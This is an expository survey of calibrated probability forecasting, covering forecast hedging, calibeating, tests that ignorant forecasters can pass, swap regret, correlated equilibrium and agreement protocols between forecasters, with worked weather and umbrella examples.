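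*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a simple method. The forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. For each forecast on the grid, she keeps a running bias, which is the frequency of rain on the days she used that forecast minus the forecast itself. An unused forecast has a bias of zero. Each day she chooses a forecast as follows.

1. Check for zero: if some forecast has a bias of zero, announce it and skip to step 4.
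2. Find neighbours: otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has a positive bias and the upper a negative one.
3. Draw: announce one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their biases.
4. Update: observe the weather and recalculate the bias of the announced forecast.

Step 2 always succeeds. The frequency of rain lies between 0 and 1, so the forecast 0 cannot have a negative bias and the forecast 1 cannot have a positive one. If no bias is zero, the sign must therefore change from positive to negative somewhere between these two forecasts.

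Suppose N = 10 and it rained on 20 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 14 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.4. The frequencies are 0.40 and 0.35, so the biases are +0.10 and −0.05. The forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3.

Another wet day would worsen the bias of the 0.3 forecast and reduce the bias of the 0.4 forecast, while a dry day would do the opposite. The product of the old bias and the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and the forecast measures this effect. If the product is positive, the day pushes the bias further from zero.

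| Weather | Product if she drew 0.3 | Product if she drew 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.0033 |
| Dry | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.0033 |

The opponent gains almost nothing from either choice. If the forecaster announced 0.3 with certainty, the opponent could make it rain and push the bias up by 0.07. The opponent's remaining gain of 0.0033 arises because the two forecasts are 0.1 apart, and a finer grid reduces it.

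Foster and Hart prove that the long-run calibration error of this method is at most 1/(2N) in expectation, or 0.05 for N = 10. No method can guarantee less on the same grid. If it rains with probability 0.05 every day, the two nearest forecasts, 0 and 0.1, are both off by 0.05.

Foster and Hart call this idea forecast hedging, and point out that it involves no prediction of the weather. The forecaster looks only at her past errors and chooses a forecast whose error will tend to cancel them. Her choice also depends on a random draw, so she may announce 0.3 or 0.4 on the same evidence. Ramsey and de Finetti would not count such a number as a degree of belief.

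### Hart's minimax proof

In 1995, Sergiu Hart found a short proof that calibrated methods exist. It starts from an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. She then knows the probability of rain each day given the past, and can announce it, rounded to the nearest of N equally spaced forecasts.

- Rounding: each announcement differs from the true probability by at most 1/(2N).
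- Chance: the frequencies of rain differ from the true probabilities, but over T days the expected average difference is at most (1/2)√(N/T). When T is at least N³, this is also at most 1/(2N).

Together they come to at most 1/N. For ten forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected error down to 0.1.

The forecaster does not in fact know the opponent's strategy. But over a fixed number of days, with finitely many possible forecasts, each side has finitely many deterministic plans, so John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem applies if both sides may randomize. It implies that if the forecaster can keep her expected error to at most 1/N against any strategy she knows in advance, then she has a single randomized strategy that does so against all of them. This step requires these conditions because, as Hart observes, "every child has a mother" doesn't generally imply that one woman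 is the mother of all children.

The easy half of the proof is close to Dawid's theorem, since a forecaster who knows the opponent's strategy is a coherent forecaster with the right prior. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who randomizes doesn't need the prior, but the proof doesn't show how to construct her strategy.

*A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2010) uses Blackwell's approachability theorem to derive a calibrated forecasting method for any finite number of outcomes. The method tracks a vector with one block for each forecast on a grid. Each block records the forecast minus the outcome on days when the forecaster uses that forecast, and zero on other days. The average vector is close to zero exactly when the calibration error is small. If the forecaster knew the probabilities of the day's outcomes, announcing the nearest grid point would keep the expected vector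 inside a small region around zero, which is all Blackwell's theorem requires.

### Deterministic forecasts under a milder standard

The counterexample of Oakes and Dawid depends on a jump at 1/2. Ordinary calibration has similar jumps, because it is computed separately for forecasts that are almost equal. Suppose it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. The forecaster is badly calibrated, even though she forecast about 30 per cent on all 300 days and it rained on 90 of them, exactly 30 per cent.

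*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather. In one version, a day with forecast q counts towards the record of forecast p with weight 1 − |q − p|/δ if q is within δ of p, and with weight zero otherwise. A forecaster is smoothly calibrated if the weighted frequencies of rain are close to the weighted averages of the forecasts.

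A deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration on every sequence, so it works even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather. Such an opponent would defeat any method for ordinary calibration. If the opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01 and 49.99 per cent. The weather then alternates too, and it rains on half of the days when the forecast is about 50 per cent.

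Vovk reaches a similar result through betting. Each day a sceptic may buy or sell tickets at a price equal to the forecast, and each ticket pays 1 if it rains. If he buys S tickets at price p, he gains S(1 − p) when it rains and loses Sp when it doesn't. A sceptic who grows rich from a small stake, without ever going into debt, has strong evidence against the forecasts. In the example of Oakes and Dawid, the sceptic can double his money every day by betting on rain when the forecast is below 1/2 and against it otherwise.

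Now suppose the sceptic must announce in advance how many tickets he will buy at each price p, and that this number, S(p), varies continuously with p. A negative S(p) means he sells. The forecaster then chooses her forecast by a simple rule.

- If S(p) is zero for some p, she announces that p, and he makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, she announces 1. He pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
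- If S(p) is negative for every p, she announces 0. He gives tickets away for nothing.

If the sceptic's stake varies continuously with the forecaster's price, then it is zero at some price, positive at every price, or negative at every price, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The forecaster names the price where the stake is zero in the first case, 1 in the second, and 0 in the third, so the sceptic's capital never grows, whatever the outcome. This protects her from losing money in any state, while coherence only protects an agent from bets that lose money in every state. But she has to know the sceptic's strategy before she names a price.

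Vovk's forecaster achieves calibration by playing against an imaginary sceptic who bets that her past errors will persist. For each possible forecast p, he multiplies each past day's error (the outcome, 1 for wet or 0 for dry, minus her forecast) by the similarity between that day's forecast and p, then adds the products to get S(p). She chooses a p that makes S(p) zero, if there is one. Suppose similarity is 1 minus the distance between two forecasts, and she forecasts 0.5 on the first day, which is wet. S(p) is then positive for every p, so she forecasts 1, and the second day is dry. Her errors are now +0.5 at a forecast of 0.5 and −1 at a forecast of 1, which makes S(p) zero at 0.5, her third forecast. If the third day is wet, her fourth forecast is 0.75. In the long run, her errors cancel out among days with similar forecasts.

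Vovk and Shafer drop the requirement of continuity and let the forecaster randomize. She can then ensure, with probability 1, that any sceptic whose strategy she knows does not become infinitely rich. A sceptic can divide his starting money among many strategies, and he becomes rich if any one of them succeeds. One forecaster can therefore pass many statistical tests at once, including tests that go beyond calibration, such as whether the frequencies converge as fast as probability theory requires.

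### Calibrated forecasts that say little

If dry and wet days alternate forever, a forecaster who always announces a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated. A forecaster who announces 0.1 before every dry day and 0.9 before every wet day is not calibrated, because it never rains after 0.1 and always rains after 0.9. But the second forecaster is far more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

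The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, separates the two. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe a forecast as a way of sorting days into groups and labelling each group with a number. The score is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration term + refinement term.

The calibration term is the average of (r(p) − p)² over all days, and measures how far the forecasts p are from the observed frequencies r(p). The refinement term is the average of r(p)(1 − r(p)), the variance of the weather within each group, and measures how well the forecaster has sorted the days. Lower values are better for both.

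| Forecasts on alternating dry and wet days | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 before dry days, 0.9 before wet days | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 before dry days, 1 before wet days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster can always bring the calibration term close to zero without knowing anything about the weather. The refinement term depends on whether the weather has a pattern and whether she has found it. If a fair coin determines the weather, no one can keep the refinement term below 0.25 in the long run.

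A stricter test requires calibration on selected days as well as overall. A forecaster who must also be calibrated on even days alone can no longer pass by always announcing 0.5 on the alternating sequence. She still can if the weather follows the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, because it then rains on half the even days and half the odd ones. Foster and Vohra report that, for any countable list of rules for selecting days, some randomized method is calibrated under all of them. The list can even contain every rule that a computer could apply to the past outcomes. *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* points out that the list must be fixed in advance, since a rule tailored to the sequence would defeat any forecaster. Foster and Vohra add that the forecaster will eventually find that her forecasts agree with the outcomes so far, but her probabilities for the future may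 still be wrong.

### Improving calibration without losing refinement

A forecaster who has found a pattern would lose it by switching to the two-neighbour method, which uses only her past errors. Foster and Hart show how to correct her forecasts while preserving how they group the days. Each time she makes a forecast, the corrector replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she made the same forecast.

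Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of the days for which she says 70 per cent. Her average squared error on those days is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33. The corrector soon announces about 0.4 on the same days, which lowers the average squared error to about 0.24. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of her calibration error of 0.3. In the long run, the corrector's Brier score is no higher than her refinement term, so he beats her score by at least her calibration term. Foster and Hart call this calibeating.

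The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if the frequency of rain after a given forecast never converges. The corrector's only extra error comes from not knowing the final frequencies in advance. On the i-th use of a forecast, relying on the past average adds at most 1/i to the total squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows logarithmically. If the original forecaster uses 11 different forecasts, the corrector's Brier score exceeds her refinement term by at most 0.061 after 1,000 days and 0.009 after 10,000.

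The corrected forecasts may be uncalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomized method that is calibrated and still matches the original forecaster's refinement term. For rain forecasts, this only requires keeping a separate set of records for each probability she forecasts and running the two-neighbour method on each set. Foster and Hart extend these results to several forecasters at once. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees of this kind cover the Brier score and logarithmic loss.

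None of these methods creates knowledge. For example, if the original forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day, the corrector has only one group of days and can learn only the overall frequency of rain.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Since someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, being calibrated is no proof of knowledge. One might hope that a better test would expose the ignorant. In 2003, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that this is impossible for a large class of tests. Foster and Vohra, who survey this literature up to 2011, give his conditions:

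- The test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- Whatever process generates the weather, the test passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The forecaster knows the test.

A randomized method can then pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence without any knowledge of the weather.

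Suppose a test lasts one day and may fail an honest expert with probability at most ε = 0.05. When the true probability of rain is 0.5, an honest expert forecasts 0.5. If the test failed that forecast after rain, it would fail the expert half the time, and the same is true if it failed the forecast after a dry day. The test must therefore pass a forecast of 0.5 whether or not it rains, so someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass by announcing 0.5.

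For longer tests, the proof resembles Hart's. If the forecaster knew the process behind the weather, she would announce the true probabilities and pass. If an opponent chose at random among several processes, the result would be another process, so she could pass in that case too. The minimax theorem then implies that a single method works against every opponent. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

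Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski later extended the result to tests without a deadline. Their theorem covers tests that must reject a bad forecaster after some finite time but need never declare that a good one has passed. The test must again, with high probability, pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, and its verdict must not depend on what the forecaster would have said if the outcomes had been different. Eran Shmaya then showed that the result holds even if a rejection may take infinitely long.

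These conditions suggest several ways out. One is to ask the forecaster for her complete theory, including her forecasts for histories that never occur. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed such a test. It assigns to every theory a small set of sequences to which the theory gives probability 1, and fails the theory if the actual sequence lies outside this set. An ignorant forecaster could still pass their original version by randomizing, but Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. Their test passes the true theory with high probability. It rejects in finite time, but the rejection can take an extremely long time, with no limit that holds for all forecasters.

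Another solution is to restrict the processes that might generate the weather. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues consider processes that a forecaster can learn from data, and for which more data eventually change her long-range predictions very little. In their test, she names a date by which she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. An informed forecaster passes, but an ignorant one can't be sure of passing. However, the tester must already know that a process of this kind generates the weather.

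Rival forecasters can be compared without such knowledge. Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify her in a fixed time, with any desired reliability. The test compares the probabilities that the two gave to what happened. On the alternating sequence, a forecaster who announces 0.1 and 0.9 gives each day's weather a probability of 0.9, while one who always announces 0.5 gives it 0.5. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence therefore grows by a factor of 1.8 per day and exceeds 350 after ten days. An uninformed forecaster can't prepare for this test, because the result depends on her rival's forecasts. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that both forecasters may pass a comparative test if neither is informed, so winning shows that a forecaster is an expert only if at least one of the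 two was.

The theorems also place no limit on how much computing the ignorant forecaster does. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that is quick to run but that she can pass only if she can factor large numbers, which most computer scientists believe to be infeasible. The outcomes spell out a number in binary, followed by a list of its factors, and the test fails any forecaster who did not give the correct factors a high probability. The test can check the factors by multiplying them, but a forecaster who doesn't know them has to find them. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster.

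## From calibrated forecasts to good decisions

An agent can act on a calibrated forecast as if it were a probability. After each forecast it takes the action with the lowest expected loss, as expected utility theory recommends to someone who believes the forecast. The agent doesn't have to believe it, because calibration alone ensures that the agent's swap regret is small. Swap regret is how much the agent could have reduced its loss, in hindsight, by choosing a replacement for each action and using it every time it had taken that action.

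### Why best responses have little swap regret

Write ℓ(a; q) for the expected loss of action a when it rains with probability q, and let all losses lie between 0 and 1. On the days with forecast p, it rained with frequency r(p), so the average loss of any action a on those days is exactly ℓ(a; r(p)). Moving q from p to r(p) changes an action's expected loss by at most |r(p) − p|. If a is the best action at p and b is any alternative, then

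ℓ(a; r(p)) ≤ ℓ(a; p) + |r(p) − p| ≤ ℓ(b; p) + |r(p) − p| ≤ ℓ(b; r(p)) + 2|r(p) − p|.

Averaging over all days bounds swap regret per day by twice the calibration error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the same factor of 2.

The forecaster in the last section had a calibration error of 0.05. Suppose an agent loses 1 when it gets soaked and 0.22 whenever it carries an umbrella, so it carries the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 0.22.

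| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Agent's action | Agent's loss | Loss of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 15 | leave umbrella | 15 | 13.2 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 26 | carry umbrella | 8.8 | 26 |

The agent should have carried an umbrella on the first 60 days as well. Its swap regret is 1.8, or 0.018 per day, well below the bound of 0.10. If 12 of those 60 days had been wet, as the forecast implied, it would have had no swap regret.

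Conversely, any miscalibration harms some agent who trusts the forecasts. Suppose an agent must report a number and loses the squared error. If the event happens on 25% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, the agent reports 0.2 on those days, but reporting 0.25 would have lowered its average loss on them by 0.05². Forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no agent who trusts them has any swap regret.

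### Swap regret and external regret

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the learner only with fixed actions. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge on 100 dry days and the tunnel on 100 wet days. The table shows how often each route would have made her late.

| Route | Dry days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 100 |
| Tunnel | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 100 | 0 |

She is late 100 times. No fixed route would have done better, so her external regret is zero. But if she had taken the ferry whenever she took the tunnel, she would never have been late, so her swap regret is 100. This can happen only when there are at least three actions. With only two, replacing one action with the other means always taking the same action, so a no-regret learner also has vanishing swap regret.

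A learner can also reduce its swap regret without forecasts. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, do this by combining copies of a no-regret algorithm such as exponential weights, one for each action.

1. Ask: each copy recommends probabilities for all N actions.
2. Balance: find probabilities p for the actions that stay the same if the learner first draws a copy from p and then draws an action from that copy's recommendation.
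3. Act: draw an action from p.
4. Share the loss: multiply every action's loss by p(i) and report the results to copy i.

Suppose copy A recommends action A with probability 0.9 and copy B recommends it with probability 0.3. The balanced probabilities are 0.75 for action A and 0.25 for action B, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If action A has a loss of 1 and action B has a loss of 0, copy A's loss is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and copy B's is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. These add up to 0.75, which is the learner's expected loss.

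The balance in step 2 makes these totals agree in every round. Copy i handles the share of the losses that the learner incurs through action i, and its guarantee means that no single replacement for i would have done much better. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' external regrets. Blum and Mansour obtain a bound of order √(TN log N), compared with √(T log N) for external regret, so the learner needs about N times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

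The reduction works for one learner and requires that learner's losses. A calibrated forecaster needs no information about the agents' actions or losses, yet the same forecasts protect all of them from regret.

### Players who forecast each other

In a game, the outcome that matters to each player is what the others do. Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each can yield or go. The table gives their payoffs and, in brackets, the probability of each pair of actions under one possible arrangement. The numbers come from *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987).

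| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 yields | 6, 6 (1/3) | 2, 7 (1/3) |
| Driver 1 goes | 7, 2 (1/3) | 0, 0 (0) |

An umpire draws an outcome with these probabilities and tells each driver only his own part. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so he expects 4 by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from the umpire's suggestions while the others follow theirs. Each driver's expected payoff is 5. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently. This game has three Nash equilibria, with expected payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔), and no mixture of them gives both drivers 5.

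A rule for departing from the suggestions is a rule for swapping one action for another. So if the players have no swap regret over a long run of games, the frequencies with which they played each combination of actions form a correlated equilibrium. The players do not need an umpire, because their shared history can correlate their choices.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, prove that if each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to each forecast, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. This is because, over the rounds in which player 1 chose x, calibration keeps the frequencies of player 2's actions close to the average of player 1's forecasts. Since x was a best response to each of these forecasts, and expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, x is also a best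 response to their average. Player 1 therefore couldn't have gained much by replacing x with another action in those rounds.

The players may drift within the set of correlated equilibria without settling on any one of them. Calibration alone does not guarantee that they reach a Nash equilibrium, because in almost every game each correlated equilibrium, Nash or not, can result from some calibrated forecasts.

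Players must also break ties the same way each time. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player always forecasts a 50 per cent chance that the other will show heads. Heads and tails are then equally good replies, so both players might show heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, and the loser could have won every round by swapping heads and tails.

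### The Bayesian route to the same equilibrium

Aumann had instead derived correlated equilibrium by assuming that the players are coherent. He included everyone's actions in the description of a state of the world and gave the players a common prior over states. Each player learns something about the state and then maximizes expected payoff. Aumann proved that the distribution of their actions under the prior is a correlated equilibrium.

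The proof is short. A player knows his own action, and given everything he knows, no other action has a higher expected payoff. This remains true after averaging over all the information that would lead him to the same action, so no rule for replacing one action with another could raise his expected payoff. The players don't have to randomize, because the probabilities describe their uncertainty about each other.

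Much depends on the common prior, which implies that people assign different probabilities only because they have different information. Hédoin (2016) calls this assumption controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. Without it, one player in matching pennies can be 90 per cent sure that the coins will match while the other is 90 per cent sure that they will differ. Both are coherent and both expect to win, though one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) assume only common knowledge that the players are rational, and derive a form of correlated equilibrium in which players may hold different probabilities.

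Foster and Vohra connect the two routes through Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster is certain she will be calibrated. With a common prior, each player is also certain that the others will be calibrated, and so expects play to approach the set of correlated equilibria. Coherent players need this common prior to be sure that play will approach the set, and they may still be wrong. Players who use the randomized methods of the last section need no prior, and the probability that play stays far from the set tends to zero. But their guarantee covers only long-run frequencies, while Aumann's theorem also applies to a game played once.

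### What a decision needs from a forecast

Foster and Vohra's proof uses calibration only to ensure that average forecasts match average outcomes. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of the days after a forecast of 0.2 and also on 30 per cent of the days after a forecast of 0.4, and the two forecasts are equally common. Both are miscalibrated, but an agent who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing by trusting them, because it treats them alike and their average is correct. Several standards weaker than calibration allow errors of this kind, and each protects certain agents from regret relative to a certain benchmark.

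| Standard | Whom it protects | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | every agent | the best action after each forecast, chosen in hindsight |
| Decision calibration | agents with losses in a chosen set | the decision rules of other agents in the set |
| U-calibration | every agent | the best fixed action |
| Omniprediction | agents with losses in a chosen set | the best rule in a chosen class, which may use other information |

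Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced decision calibration for problems with many outcomes, such as diagnosing a skin lesion. Full calibration would require checking the frequencies of all diseases after every possible list of probabilities, which takes data exponential in the number of diseases. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that calibration over many outcomes is also slow for arbitrary sequences, because faster calibration would give a learner lower swap regret than any learner can guarantee.

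Decision calibration instead requires the forecasts to let each agent in the set correctly calculate its average loss, both under its own decision rule and under the other agents' rules. A hospital then cannot reduce its average loss by adopting another hospital's rule, and it knows that loss in advance, even if it never learns its patients' outcomes. If the set includes every possible loss function, decision calibration is equivalent to full calibration. For agents with a limited number of actions, Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration with an amount of data polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. Their guarantee holds on average over cases drawn at random from one population, so it does not apply to individual patients.

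*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) defines the U-calibration error as the largest external regret of any agent with bounded payoffs who trusts the forecasts. A small error limits every such agent's regret, but only relative to fixed actions. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80 per cent of the time on both wet and dry days. Her Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 of someone who always announces 0.5. An agent must bet each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. An agent who trusts the forecasts gains 0.3 per day on average, but would have gained 0.4 by betting on rain every day.

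U-calibrated forecasts can still be miscalibrated. If a forecaster announces a 1/4 chance of rain before every dry day and a 3/4 chance before every wet day, no agent that acts on the forecasts would do better by taking the same action every day. But an agent that loses 0.2 by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting soaked will carry one every day, although it never rains after a forecast of 1/4. Correcting the forecasts would save it 0.2 on each dry day.

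Omniprediction requires forecasts that let every agent in the set do about as well as the best rule in a given class, where the rules can use outside information. On alternating dry and wet days, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but it fails this requirement if the class includes "carry an umbrella on even days". *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) derives such guarantees by requiring the forecasts to correctly estimate both the agent's own loss and the loss of each rule in the class. Since the agent's action has a forecast loss no higher than any rule's, its actual loss is then at most slightly higher.

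### One forecaster for all agents

Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized method for forecasting yes-or-no events whose total expected U-calibration error over T rounds is of order √T. An agent who trusts the forecasts does about as well as if it ran exponential weights itself. No method can reduce total calibration error to order √T.

Some agents could do better on their own, however. An agent scored by squared error can keep its regret to order log T by announcing the frequency of rain so far. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an agent can do worse by trusting the earlier method. If it never rains in 10,000 days, that method still has at least a 12 per cent chance, on each of days 2 to 101, of forecasting rain with certainty. The paper's own method for yes-or-no events adds random noise to the frequency so far,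 typically about 1/√t on day t. The noise adds only about log T to the squared-error agent's total loss. For an agent with two actions, the noise has the same effect as Hannan's random additions to past losses, so that agent's regret is of order √T.

Swap regret is harder to control for all agents at once. Hu and Wu's Calibration Decision Loss is the largest average gain that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get from recalibrated forecasts. It lies between the square of the calibration error and twice that error. Suppose a forecaster uses a hundred equally common forecasts spaced 0.01 apart, and the frequency of rain is always 0.01 above the forecast, so her calibration error is 0.01. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella chooses wrongly only when its cut-off lies between the forecast and the corresponding frequency. This happens on about 1 per cent of days, and the agent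 loses at most 0.01 on each, so its average loss is at most about 0.0001 per day.

Hu and Wu use this gap to construct a single sequence of forecasts of yes-or-no events that guarantees every agent expected swap regret of order √T log T, however many actions the agent has. This order is optimal up to the logarithmic factor, because fair coin tosses alone cause regret of order √T.

The rate depends on the agents' losses. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* lowers it to about T^(1/3) for logarithmic loss and some important classes of bounded losses, while the 2025 method guarantees about T^(2/3) for the rest. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) considers a learner who picks a number between 0 and 1 each round and faces a new convex loss whose slope never exceeds 1. It reduces the swap regret from about T^(2/3) to √T log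 T, and this result also yields calibrated forecasts of medians.

### Estimating the loss from a sample

An agent deciding whether to trust a forecaster would like to use past forecasts to estimate its potential losses. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that the Calibration Decision Loss cannot provide this estimate. Suppose each day's forecast is the true probability of rain, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but almost surely never repeats a forecast. An agent with squared-error loss could therefore, in hindsight, replace each forecast with that day's outcome, so it appears to have a swap regret of at least 1/9 per day, however long the record. Any measure that bounds the swap regret of all agents who respond exactly to the forecasts has the same problem.

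One remedy is to consider only replacements that keep the forecasts in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this misses some kinds of miscalibration, such as overconfidence. They allow all replacements but have the agent round each forecast before acting on it. As in Hart's proof, rounding errors and chance errors balance when the agent uses about T^(1/3) different values for T observations. The estimate of the loss is then accurate to order T^(−1/3). Their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, can be estimated with close to the best possible accuracy and also bounds the swap regret of every agent who rounds appropriately.

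## Agreement between calibrated forecasters without a common prior

Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from a common prior, whereas Foster and Vohra reached it through calibration. Another of Aumann's theorems allows a similar comparison. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. They may have quite different evidence, and neither has to know the other's.

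### Agreement between coherent agents

This example adapts one of Aumann's. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Alice learns only whether the card is among the lower two or the upper two. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3.

Alice and Bob can each work out the other's probability, but the probabilities are not yet common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the card is the 3, in which case Alice couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Suppose Bob announces 1/3 and Alice replies that she is still at 1/2. If the card were the 3, Bob's announcement would have ruled out the 4, and Alice's probability would have dropped to zero. So Bob rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

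The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge, which here is cards 1 and 2 at the end of the conversation. We divide this set according to what Alice might have learned. Her probability for the event is the same in every part, so it is also the probability of the event in the whole set. Dividing the same set according to what Bob might have learned shows that his probability equals this number too.

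Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, and that this might count against the common prior assumption. But he added that they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) proves a bound on how many messages two people who share a prior need to exchange before they approximately agree. They take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(ε²δ) messages, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, however much each person knows.

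The proof relies on Alice, once she has announced her estimate, having to expect Bob's next estimate to equal hers on average. If she gives useful quantum computers a 90 per cent chance of existing by 2050 and Bob has just said 5 per cent, she should expect her reply to move him to about 90 per cent. Aaronson remarks that human conversations are nothing like this. Between coherent agents, successive estimates behave like a random walk, with steps larger than ε whenever the two disagree by more than ε. As long as such disagreement has a probability of at least δ, each message raises the mean square of the estimates by more than ε²δ. Since the mean square cannot exceed 1, disagreement can remain that likely for only a limited number of messages.

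Aaronson also gave a method for agents with limited computing power, but its running time is exponential in 1/(ε⁶δ³), and this quantity is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. The 1 − δ probability of agreement is also calculated under the shared prior. If that prior is wrong, the true state may be one that both agents consider almost impossible, so they can be sure only that they expect to agree.

### Calibration conditional on the other's last message

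*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a form of calibration. Its example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model was trained on more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things missing from the model's data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each day's case, the model sends a forecast between 0 and 1, the doctor replies with another, and they alternate until two successive forecasts differ by less than ε. Both then receive the outcome. The cases may arrive in any order and need not be drawn from a probability distribution.

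Ordinary calibration does not guarantee agreement. If dry and wet days alternate, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated but could disagree forever with one who correctly says 0 or 1. Collina and colleagues therefore require each party to be calibrated separately for each forecast it may have just received. Across all the days on which the conversation reached a given round, the other party had just said v′, and this party replied v, the average outcome must be v. The forecaster who always says 0.5 fails this test because it never rains on the days when the other has just said 0.

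Under this condition, called conversation calibration, each continued disagreement improves the forecasts. Suppose that on 100 days the model predicted 0.5 and the doctor replied with 0.7. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, the event happened on 70 of those days. Over all 100 days, the model's average squared error is 0.25 and the doctor's is 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts.

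In general, on days when a reply differs from the last forecast by at least ε, it lowers the average squared error by at least ε². If the parties still disagree by that much on more than a fraction δ of all days, the reply lowers the average over all days by more than ε²δ. This average starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such replies.

For ε = δ = 0.1, each message lowers the average squared error by at least 0.001 as long as more than a tenth of the conversations continue. On at least 90 per cent of days, the parties' forecasts therefore come within 0.1 of each other after at most 1,000 messages. If the first forecasts have an average squared error of 0.25, about 250 messages are enough.

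A party can turn any existing predictor into a conversation-calibrated one.

1. Start: send the predictor's own forecast.
2. Sort: after each reply, find the earlier days on which the conversation reached the same round with a reply in the same narrow range.
3. Answer: apply a calibrated forecasting method to the outcomes of those days alone, and send the result.
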